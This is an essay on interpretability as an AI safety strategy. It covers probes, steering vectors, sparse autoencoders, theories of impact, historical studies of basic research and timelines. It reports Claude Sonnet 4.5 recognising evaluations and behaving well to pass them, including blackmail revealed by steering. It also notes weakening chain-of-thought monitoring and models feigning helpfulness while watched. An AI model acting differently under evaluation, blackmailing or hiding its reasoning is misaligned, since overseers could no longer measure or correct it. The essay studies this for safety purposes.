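# Does understanding neural networks make AI safer? The case for and against interpretability research as a safety strategy

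## What interpretability research is, and how it could make AI safer

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Chatbots and AI agents run on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text. Companies and universities study the insides of these models out of scientific interest and in the hope of making AI safer, meaning less likely to deceive people, assist in attacks or act against its developers' intentions. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* (2025), a catalogue of research agendas, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse engineering, the field's most ambitious branch, which tries to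 recover a model's algorithms piece by piece.

### Why nobody can look up what a network will do

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, and other programmers can read them. The developers of a neural network specify only the structure of its calculation, and training sets the numbers in it, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of repetitions, the network can produce fluent prose and working code, though nobody wrote rules for either. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network's capabilities are learned rather than designed.

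People who have a copy of a network can read every weight and record every activation, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. But the network's parts are not labeled. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, the individual units of the calculation. No document describes what any of them does.

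In *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), the AI policy writer Dean Ball compares neural networks to early steam engines, which engineers knew worked long before thermodynamics explained why. The field's favourite comparison is with software. Elhage and colleagues (2021), quoted at length in testingthewaters's *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), wrote that researchers try to reverse engineer a model much as a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because a network, unlike a compiled program, was never written as source code, so there may be no short, readable version to find.

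### The basic concepts in one example

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model has recognised that a conversation is a test. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that developers may then overestimate or underestimate how often the model will misbehave in real use.

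In a toy model with three neurons, each text produces three activations. In this invented example, the activations average (2, 1, 3) over many texts that look like tests and (0, 1, 2) over ordinary texts. The difference between these averages, (2, 0, 1), is a direction that stands for the concept "this is a test". A concept or property that a network represents internally, often as such a direction, is called a feature.

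A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. In the toy model, it can multiply each of a text's activations by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. A new text with activations (2, 5, 3) scores 4 + 0 + 3 = 7. The average test scores 7 and the average ordinary text scores 2, so a threshold halfway between them, at 4.5, flags the new text as a test.

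Researchers can also add the same direction to the activations, or subtract it, to change the network's behaviour. A direction used this way is called a steering vector. Subtracting (2, 0, 1) from (2, 5, 3) leaves (0, 5, 2), which lowers the probe's score from 7 to 2, and the network continues computing from the new values. In symbols, with *h* for the activations and *v* for the direction, the probe computes *h · v*, and steering replaces *h* with *h* − α*v*, where α sets the strength.

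*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jack Lindsey's team at the AI company Anthropic used this method on a real model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers don't intend) had dropped to 0%. But the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When the team derived a direction from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

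Real networks are harder to read than the toy because neurons rarely seem to do one job each. After the subtraction, the toy text still has activations (0, 5, 2), which might stand for "this is a recipe". The third neuron is therefore part of both the test feature and the recipe feature. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. A famous example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by packing unrelated features into the same neurons. This packing makes features interfere with each other. In the toy, the recipe feature scores 2 on the test probe although it has nothing to do with tests. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), disputes that superposition explains the classic examples.

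If superposition is right, researchers have to separate the features before they can study them. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A good one would rewrite (2, 5, 3) as (2, 0, 1) plus (0, 5, 2), where the first part represents "test" and the second "recipe". Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need labelled examples of what it should find, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for. On many practical tasks, though, simpler methods have done as well or better.

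A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the example, a feature for "scoring rubric" and a feature for "implausible company name" might both feed into "this is a test", which might feed into a feature that favours cautious answers. Newer tools are meant to read a model's intermediate steps more directly. One is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*.

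Methods that use a model's internals are called white-box methods. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts.

### Three meanings of understanding

The word "understanding" covers three abilities in this field, and a research team can have one without the others.

The most modest kind of interpretability work is describing one part of a network. A researcher who shows that a certain direction in the network's activations is active on tests and inactive elsewhere has described a feature. Most published results include a description of this kind.

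Predicting what a model will do with an input nobody has tried is harder than describing its parts. A description of one part may not be enough, Hindustan Times notes, because behaviour comes from many parts acting together. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the newspaper a deliberately odd example in which a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron that represents socks. Someone could label both neurons correctly and still miss the plan. Some descriptions do yield predictions. If a single direction governs whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and researchers can check whether it does.

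Changing a model's behaviour reliably means that an intervention has the intended effect, without unwanted side effects, in conditions beyond those of the experiment. The Sonnet 4.5 case shows that a team can make some progress towards this with what Nanda, Engels and colleagues stress was a highly incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model. It also shows why reliability is hard to achieve, since several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but failed to bring out the blackmail that other vectors revealed. It is also difficult to verify that a change in behaviour comes from the missing test concept and not from a side effect of the intervention. The title of preliminary work by Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) in *Circuits Updates* states that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour, which suggests that a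 clear label for a feature is not enough to predict this.

Sharkey and colleagues tie understanding to the two more demanding abilities, predicting behaviour and reaching practical goals. That is the better standard for safety, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it will do, and a catalogue of its parts is useful only to the extent that it helps predict that.

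### Routes from understanding to safety

A theory of impact describes the steps by which research would make AI safer. The theories proposed for interpretability follow six routes, each leading to someone's decision.

| Route | What interpretability would add | A decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws before release | An alignment audit, which searches a finished model for hidden or unwanted goals | Whether to release the model |
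| Monitoring in use | Probes that check activations while the model works | Whether to block an answer or stop an agent |
| Explaining incidents | Evidence on why a model did something harmful | Whether to treat the act as confusion or as intent, and what to repair |
| Guiding training | A view of what training is teaching the model, and ways to alter it | Whether to continue, change or restart a training run |
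| Giving assurance | Evidence that regulators and rival developers can check | Whether to permit a system, or to trust its maker |
| General scientific knowledge | Principles that hold across models, including future ones | Which risks to prepare for |

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022), a blog post, is the historical source for most of these arguments. It collected 19 arguments then circulating among researchers for how interpretability would reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. Nanda, then at Anthropic, wrote it in one to three hours and presented it as scattered, early-stage thinking. Several entries propose inspecting a finished model, either for misalignment in general or only for deception, which Nanda thought a much easier goal. Others propose improving human feedback, building interpretability tools into the training process, or catching misalignment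 early in a training run. Some are about social effects. Developers may cooperate more easily if they can inspect one another's systems, regulators could write better rules, and researchers who got used to understanding their models might notice how little they understood before. The rest are mostly scientific, such as forecasting sudden jumps in ability, or learning from a model how it solves a problem and then doing the task without it.

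Nanda also had a small discussion group rate the entries. The highest-rated idea was that interpretability multiplies the value of other safety research by showing why a model gives misaligned answers. Auditing for deception came second, auditing in general third, and cooperation between developers last. One entry rejects the exercise on the grounds that researchers may not need a theory of impact when understanding a black box could hardly fail to help. The ratings were quick impressions, and Nanda asked readers not to take them seriously, but they show what a group of people close to the field found plausible in 2022.

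The list does not include monitoring a deployed model while it works, and it covers incident investigation only indirectly. Both have since become central. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic now needs interpretability to understand instances of misaligned behaviour, catch them as they happen, and anticipate how training will shape a model. Part of the reason is that black-box monitoring may be getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2, a 2026 Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor has less to read in its chain of thought.

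### When an insight becomes a safety outcome

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in a comment under Nanda's longlist that auditing a model may not prevent harm. If the audit finds that the model is fine, releasing it without the audit would have done no harm. If the audit finds that the model is deadly, the developer holds it back, but somebody less careful releases a similar one. By this argument, the audit helps only if its result convinces other people and the time they gain makes a difference. Shah later judged that the comment undersold audits, because rivals who know that a company inspects its models deeply may feel less pressure to race it. Another commenter added that finding a fault directly helps only a developer who can understand and fix it, rather than just retraining the model and hoping for a better result.

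These objections suggest a distinction between safety outcomes and published insights. A safety outcome is a decision that somebody changes or a harm that somebody prevents. A published insight is a new, true statement about a network, which may or may not lead to a safety outcome. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the finding that a certain direction tracks "this is a test" is an insight. The corrected rate of 8% is a better measurement, which becomes a safety outcome when the developer acts on it, for example by retraining the model, delaying its release or adding a safeguard.

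Insights can also help indirectly. Nanda, Engels and colleagues argue that most discoveries about today's models will not be directly useful, because future models will be so different, and that these discoveries are mainly valuable for showing which methods work. They cite their own finding that a language model contains features marking whether it knows facts about a person or thing. They valued this finding less for what it revealed about false answers than as evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find things researchers did not expect. Such indirect contributions must still eventually influence a decision, though later and through other people's work.

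There are four competing positions on whether understanding neural networks makes AI safer in this sense, and on how directly researchers must aim at safety for it to do so.

- Understanding is worth seeking without a plan, because, as Richard Ngo argues in a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory, and asking for a theory of impact steers people away from discoveries of that size.
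- Networks should be understood completely, an aim also called ambitious interpretability, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traces to Chris Olah's programme to open the black box and understand all its pieces.
- Interpretability is a poor bet as a safety strategy, a view that Dan Hendrycks has held for years and acted on by leaving the subject out of the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.
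- Partial understanding is enough if researchers tie it to safety problems and test it on proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals they cannot yet test directly; Nanda, Engels and colleagues call this pragmatic interpretability.

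## The case for seeking understanding without a plan for using it

One objection to seeking understanding without a plan for using it is that safety research, unlike most science, has a deadline. The case for this approach depends on how often open-ended research produces useful results and how long they take to arrive.

### The argument and its premises

The bluntest version of this case is an entry in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* that offers no theory of impact. Nanda asked how "actually understanding how our black box systems work" could fail to help, and filed the entry under "epistemic learned helplessness", a half-joking name for giving up on arguments one can't settle. The discussion group that rated the list placed the entry 15th out of 19. In a later comment, Nanda still went back and forth between thinking about impact and simply trying to do good science,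 but preferred keeping many possible uses in mind to working backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change".

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has defended this position in two comments. One replies to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023), which argues that other methods usually serve the same safety goals better. Ngo called this "the wrong type of reasoning to do about novel scientific research", because breakthroughs "open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine before those breakthroughs". He argued that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical use. Ngo considers interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks learn, and thinks this alone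 is enough to recommend it. In the same comment, he concedes that the field was probably putting too many of its junior researchers on interpretability.

Ngo's other comment, the one about Newton and Darwin, was posted in December 2025 under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In that post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it wanted its work to pay off within about ten years. Ngo asked readers to imagine the two scientists predicting the uses of their theories before inventing them, and then considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. For the most important breakthroughs, Ngo wrote, it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" beforehand.

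Later in that exchange, Ngo added a reason specific to safety. If a scientific approach to making AI safe works, people will know in advance that it works. An engineer who improves a model by trial and error may also succeed, but partly by luck. Knowing in advance matters much more for a system that could do irreversible harm on its first serious failure than for a product that a company can recall.

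Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. The uses of the most important discoveries are usually impossible to foresee.
2. Researchers who must name a use in advance will therefore tend to avoid the questions that lead to such discoveries.
3. Nobody has a principled understanding of neural networks, and interpretability is the best available route to one.
4. Such an understanding would very probably help to make AI safer.
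5. Therefore some researchers should study the insides of neural networks without a plan for using what they find.

The conclusion is modest, since it applies only to some unspecified number of researchers. The premise that understanding would help has support outside the AI safety community. Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that AI urgently needs scientific theories, and compares doing without them to epidemiologists deciding they don't need genetics. Even Charbel-Raphaël Segerie later wrote that explaining how models work has "genuine value that I was dismissing".

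But understanding neural networks can improve them without making them safer. Potts lists several cases in which interpretability improved AI. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for tracing a network's decisions to build a leading image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that spot a repeated pattern and continue it, led to better designs for another type of network. These cases rebut the claim that interpretability never leads to anything, but they mostly made models perform better, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect that safety will benefit too.

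The premise about planning is also open to dispute. Rohin Shah, who replied to Ngo in the same thread, holds that the vast majority of progress comes from engineering-type work, which here includes much of what universities call science. On this view, a set of partial measures could prevent catastrophe even if nobody could be certain beforehand that they would. Ngo doesn't claim that everyone dies without deep understanding, but he and Shah disagree about how much to trust measures that nobody can be sure will work.

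Another commenter asked whether open-ended curiosity was what produced dangerous AI in the first place. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field put this aim on hold when it found that building larger networks improved its scores. Ngo admitted that such an account is easy to construct after the fact.

### The evidence from the history of science

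Dean Ball's comparison of neural networks with early steam engines, mentioned in the previous section, is a good test of the argument because the dates are known. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. In 1824, Sadi Carnot published the analysis that became the foundation of thermodynamics, so engineers built and improved engines for 112 years without a theory of them.

Carnot's theory then gave engine makers a limit on efficiency that they could not have found by tinkering. In its modern form, the theory says that an engine can turn at most 1 − *T*cold/*T*hot of its heat into work, where the temperatures are those of its cold and hot parts, measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and releases heat at 30°C (303 kelvin) can never exceed 1 − 303/373, or about 19%, however well it is designed. To do better, the maker needs hotter steam.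 With a comparable result for AI, developers would know what a safety method cannot achieve before they relied on it. But Carnot was trying to explain how engines could be improved, so his example supports understanding a technology that already works much more than it supports seeking that understanding without a use in mind.

Electricity is a better example for Ngo's argument. Michael Faraday discovered in 1831 that a moving magnet produces a current, and he could hardly have planned for Thomas Edison's first commercial power station in New York, which opened in 1882. That 51-year delay makes the lesson difficult to apply to AI.

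Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War, turned such examples into a policy. In *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the US president, Bush defined basic research as work "performed without thought of practical ends" and called it the pacemaker of technological progress. Basic research builds up a stock of knowledge that inventors draw on later. Bush also warned that applied research drives out basic research when the two compete under pressure for quick results, so governments should protect basic research. This resembles Ngo's worry about plans. In 1950, Congress founded the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research. Bush argued from examples, but two government agencies later tried to measure the effect of basic research.

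The Department of Defense went first, with a study called Project Hindsight. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris missile, a transport aircraft and two naval mines. They looked for technology that older systems with the same purpose had lacked, and traced each new technology back to "events", their term for a new idea together with the work that tested it. Each team had about three months per system and looked only at work done since the Second World War. The teams documented 710 events, which they estimated to be a third to a half of those they could have found.

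*Project Hindsight*, a 1967 *Science* article by Sherwin and Isenson, classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% of the events, or about two, came from undirected science, meaning research that nobody had aimed at a practical problem. The final report, also titled *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), adds that 61% of the events aimed to meet the requirements of a specific system. These findings seemed to contradict Bush's claim that basic research is the pacemaker of technological progress.

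The National Science Foundation, whose purpose was in question, commissioned its own study, TRACES. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology chose five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic materials called ferrites that early computers used for memory, and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. They traced the origins of these innovations as far back as the 1850s. For ferrites, they started with crystal chemistry in 1895. About 70% of the events they counted were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge.

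| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Starting point | 20 military systems, most with an older equivalent | 5 new civilian innovations |
| Period covered | From the Second World War | From the 1850s |
| Share from research without a practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |
| Delay before use | About 9 years for directed basic research, 20 or more for some undirected research | Non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation |

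Critics of Project Hindsight attributed its results to the short period it covered, since a study that begins in 1945 can't include the physics of 1900. Sherwin and Isenson said that their results did not call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. But Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore, who compared Hindsight with TRACES in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), point to other differences. Hindsight's teams studied improvements to existing weapons, while the TRACES researchers studied wholly new products, which one would expect to be closer to basic science. The TRACES teams also classified events under much looser rules, and some of what they called non-mission research might have counted as technology under Hindsight's. Each agency's study supported the kind of research that agency funded. Both studies also counted events equally, so the transistor counted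 the same as a minor component.

Neither study can show how likely open-ended research is to pay off, because both began with successes and worked backwards. Judging a whole group by its successful members is called survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 research programmes start without a plan and 10 lead to great inventions, while 200 start with a plan and 5 do. A historian who traces the 15 inventions will find that two-thirds came from programmes without a plan, even though programmes with a plan were two and a half times as likely to succeed (2.5% against 1%). Ngo's examples have the same weakness. Newton, Darwin and Galileo are famous because their work mattered, and their contemporaries whose curiosity led nowhere are mostly forgotten. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that its final report risked significant errors of omission because it studied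 only research known to have been used.

But the same report also contains evidence for Ngo's view. It argued that people who merely wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier probably could not have invented the transistor without knowing the quantum theory of electrons in solids. In several cases, an important contribution came from a scientist whose peers disagreed about the merit of the approach, and who had to leave the group and find new money. The report concluded that every field needs several sources of funding. A field that judged every proposal by one theory of impact would probably turn such scientists away.

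In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes argued that whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether practical use inspires it are separate questions, so the same research can do both. Niels Bohr studied the structure of the atom without regard to use, while Thomas Edison developed electric lighting without much interest in theory. Louis Pasteur sought both understanding and use when he studied microbes to solve practical problems such as spoiled alcohol and disease, and his work led to the new science of microbiology.

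Much interpretability research, like Pasteur's work, seeks both understanding and practical use. Someone who studies how a model represents the fact that it is being tested may want to know how networks store concepts and also want trustworthy tests. Ngo's position doesn't exclude such work, and in replying to Segerie, Ngo asked for lines of research that "allow useful feedback". Ngo and DeepMind's team, which is sceptical of basic science without clear milestones, therefore disagree less than the Newton example suggests. Researchers who have no plan for using a result can still make predictions that an experiment could refute. There is little historical support for research that has neither a planned use nor such predictions.

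### Whether understanding would arrive in time

Newton's mechanics was no less valuable because its uses came later. But understanding neural networks can make a dangerous system safer only if that understanding exists when someone must decide whether to build, release or trust the system. Amodei therefore hopes that the field will succeed before models "reach an overwhelming level of power".

Forecasters disagree widely about how much time remains. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, all the forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow progress a great deal. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, the AI researcher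 Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. The gap is partly due to the forecasts describing different milestones, but someone planning a research career would have roughly one year under the first forecast and 14 under Erdil's.

The measured delays between research and its use are long. In Project Hindsight, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon system. In the TRACES data, 30% of non-mission events had occurred by 30 years before the innovation and 70% by 20 years before, so the midpoint was about 25 years before. Interpretability may well be faster, since its experiments run on computers and the people who use its results often work at the same company as the researchers. Researchers described steering vectors for language models by 2023, and Anthropic used one in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. But this example was also picked after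 it succeeded, so it is not evidence about ideas that have yet to find a use.

An illustrative calculation shows how much the delay matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose that an open-ended research programme has a 40% chance of ever producing something useful for safety, and that, if it does, the median delay is 15 years. Suppose also that the use is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. Then half of the eventual uses arrive in the first 15 years, half of the remainder in the next 15, and so on. The chance of a use within *t* years is

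0.40 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/15)).

For three years, 2^(−3/15) is 0.87, so 13% of eventual uses have arrived, and 13% of 40% is about 5%.

Assuming a steady rate of arrival favours early uses, because a use that hasn't yet arrived is as likely to come in the first year as in the tenth. Real delays may cluster, so the last column of the table assumes that about two-thirds of them fall between 7.5 and 30 years, with the same median.

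| Time available | Chance of a safety use, steady arrival | Chance of a safety use, clustered delays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (AI Futures Project) | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 years | 5% | 0.4% |
| 14 years (Erdil's median) | 19% | 18% |
| 3 years, with research five times as fast | 20% | 20% |

The programme is equally good in every row. Someone who accepts Erdil's date can expect nearly half of its eventual value to arrive in time, while someone who expects AI to take over research within three years can expect at most an eighth.

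Suppose instead that a project aimed at a specific safety use has only a 15% chance of ever working, but a median delay of two years if it does. If successes arrive at a constant rate, the project has a 10% chance of producing a use within three years and a 15% chance within 14. It is more likely than the open-ended programme to produce a use in time only if less than about ten years remain.

These figures leave out the size of the benefit, which is what Ngo's argument is about. A breakthrough on the scale of thermodynamics would be worth many ordinary safety tools. With three years left and steady arrival, the open-ended programme is the better choice if its use would be worth about twice as much as the planned project's. With clustered delays, its use would have to be worth more than 20 times as much. Even if Ngo is right about Newton and Darwin, the choice depends on the expected delay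 and on how much more a breakthrough would be worth, and nobody has measured either for interpretability.

### Whether AI researchers could shorten the delay

Based on the table's last row, defenders of open-ended research could reply that the AI progress that brings the deadline nearer would also speed up their work. If AI agents can do five years of research in one, three years would yield 15 years' worth, and the chance of a use would rise from 5% to 20%.

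Some evidence suggests that AI agents can do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

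This may carry over only partly to basic science. As the paper's title indicates, people had already characterised the failures the agents worked on. Each failure also had a score, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score fell, and try another. Research without a plan has no such score at the start, and much of the work is deciding which puzzle to pursue. Parts of it do resemble the agents' task. For example, an agent can test a great many claims like the claim that a particular direction in a network's activations controls refusals. It is less clear that an agent would see, as Carnot did, which simple question about a complicated machine has a general answer.

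The delay between a discovery and its use also includes steps other than research. Someone has to notice that a finding is relevant to a safety problem, developers have to trust it, and a company has to change a decision because of it. Suppose, again for illustration, that research accounts for half of the 15 years and becomes five times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The median delay falls to 1.5 + 7.5 = 9 years, and under steady arrival the chance of a use within three years is about 8%, which is better than 5% but far below 20%.

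Faster research also weakens the case for starting now. Suppose the fivefold speed-up applies to the whole process but begins a year from now, with two years then remaining. A programme that starts today gets one ordinary year and two fast ones, equivalent to 11 years of work, and has a 16% chance of finding a use. A programme that waits for the agents gets the equivalent of 10 years and a 15% chance. The year of human effort therefore adds about one percentage point, unless it supplies something the agents would otherwise lack, such as a well-posed question or people who understand the insides of networks well enough to tell whether an agent's explanation is right.

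## The case for understanding a network completely

Researchers who pursue ambitious interpretability want to explain nearly all of a network's computation. Unlike Ngo, they have a particular use in mind, which is to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism.

### What a partial map leaves open

Ruling out a dangerous mechanism requires understanding more of a network than finding one does. Researchers can prove that a model has a circuit for deceiving its users by finding one, but to prove that it has none, they need to know what every part of the network does, or at least every part that could belong to such a circuit.

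*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Chris Olah and other Anthropic researchers, argues that a complete list of a model's features would be a promising tool for gaining confidence that the model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. The paper reasons that only someone with the full list can say that no feature does a certain thing. Olah later told TIME (*Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long*, 2024) that real understanding might reveal whether models "actually are safe, or whether they just appear safe", and that reaching it would take a lot of progress.

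Researchers who have explained most of a model's features could still miss the dangerous ones, because the explained features are not a random sample. People explain the easy ones first, so a mechanism that rarely operates, or that matches no familiar concept, is more likely than others to be left unexplained. An opponent's argument that a sample is enough, as it is in opinion polling, would be stronger if the sample were random. If ten features were dangerous and researchers checked a random 90% of all features, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.1 to the power of 10, or one in ten billion. With only one dangerous feature, the chance would be 10%. The researchers would also have to recognise a dangerous feature when they saw it.

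### The agenda from Olah to Gao

The programme began with image models. In a 2020 article, Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described features that connect into circuits, such as a car detector that combines detectors for wheels and windows. They compared their work to the first observations of cells under a microscope. Superposition then seemed to rule out reading neurons one by one, so in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model to break it into parts that are easier to understand. Anthropic extended the method to a commercial model the next year. Enthusiasm faded when different teams' maps of the same model disagreed, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts.

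*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, April 2025) describes a race between interpretability and the models' abilities. Amodei wanted something like a brain scan for AI, a check-up with a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, and expected researchers to achieve it within five to ten years. But Amodei also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

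That goal is weaker than a complete explanation, since a doctor can detect most diseases without understanding the whole body. It also falls short of what the argument about the remainder requires, because a test that detects most problems cannot show that none are left. According to the essay, the remainder was large. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the features.

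Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, defended the aim of understanding networks completely in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), while other teams were giving it up. One of Gao's reasons is that different hypotheses about a model can predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that wants to help and one that only pretends to while people are watching would give the same answers in a test. Gao compares testing from outside to debugging a program by making it print messages, where each experiment yields a little information and the overall picture can mislead. Gao compares looking at the mechanism to using a proper debugger, which reveals assumptions programmers did not know they were making.

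Gao's other reason, which resembles Ngo's point about trial and error, is that future systems will differ from today's. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when the conditions it depends on no longer hold.

Gao also thinks the ambitious aim gives researchers clear feedback. Gao's team had trained small language models in which most of the weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. For each simple task, the team looked for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do the task after they replaced every other part's activation with its average value. A circuit that passes this test is sufficient, and a smaller circuit is a better explanation. However, these models are far more expensive to train than ordinary ones of the same ability, so the result shows that people can build a more readable network, but not whether they can read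 the ones that companies release.

### The claim that networks are already clean

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks are readable too. Cammarata had worked on the 2020 article with Olah, later started OpenAI's project on explaining neurons automatically, and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The essay's claim is a working hypothesis, and it contradicts some of Cammarata's best-known work.

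Researchers have proposed two explanations for a neuron that responds to several things. One is that the network groups similar things together and people fail to see the similarity. The other is superposition, in which unrelated things share a neuron. This works because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. Cammarata helped propose both explanations and now thinks the first was basically right.

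Whether researchers can tell how complete an explanation is depends partly on why neurons seem to have several unrelated meanings. If superposition is the main cause, researchers have to work from extracted features, and nobody knows how many the full list should contain. If each neuron instead has a meaning that people can state, researchers can count the neurons, so a claim to have explained 90% of them refers to a known total.

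Cammarata's leading example is the famous cat and car neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. After re-examining the images that activate it most, Cammarata concluded that it detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not have predicted them.

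The essay also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and researchers assumed that later neurons read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had been the strongest sign of disorder, since almost none of its neurons made sense. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones used broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things, with one neuron for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds.

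This is good evidence that better design makes networks more readable, but weaker evidence about the original network, which did have confusing neurons. Cammarata also retrained the original design and found that even its least readable neurons had grown into neighbouring concepts. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) had reached a less favourable result for neurons. Gorton used sparse autoencoders on the model's early layers to find curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons and to split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

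For language models, Cammarata relies on an idea called recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's meaning branches during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. In a larger model, another neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's account of decoding the addresses and finding "pr" words there too.

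This kind of argument is risky because a clever reader can find something in common in almost any list. Dean Ball illustrates the method in *The Beauty of Something Grown* with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which, he points out, Italy produces. To tell whether the network represents the unifying idea or the reader supplied it, researchers have to use the idea to predict cases they haven't yet seen.

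### How researchers judged the neurons

Cammarata audited the neurons of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each side, or pole, may have its own meaning, so Cammarata counted the two poles separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In a few small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

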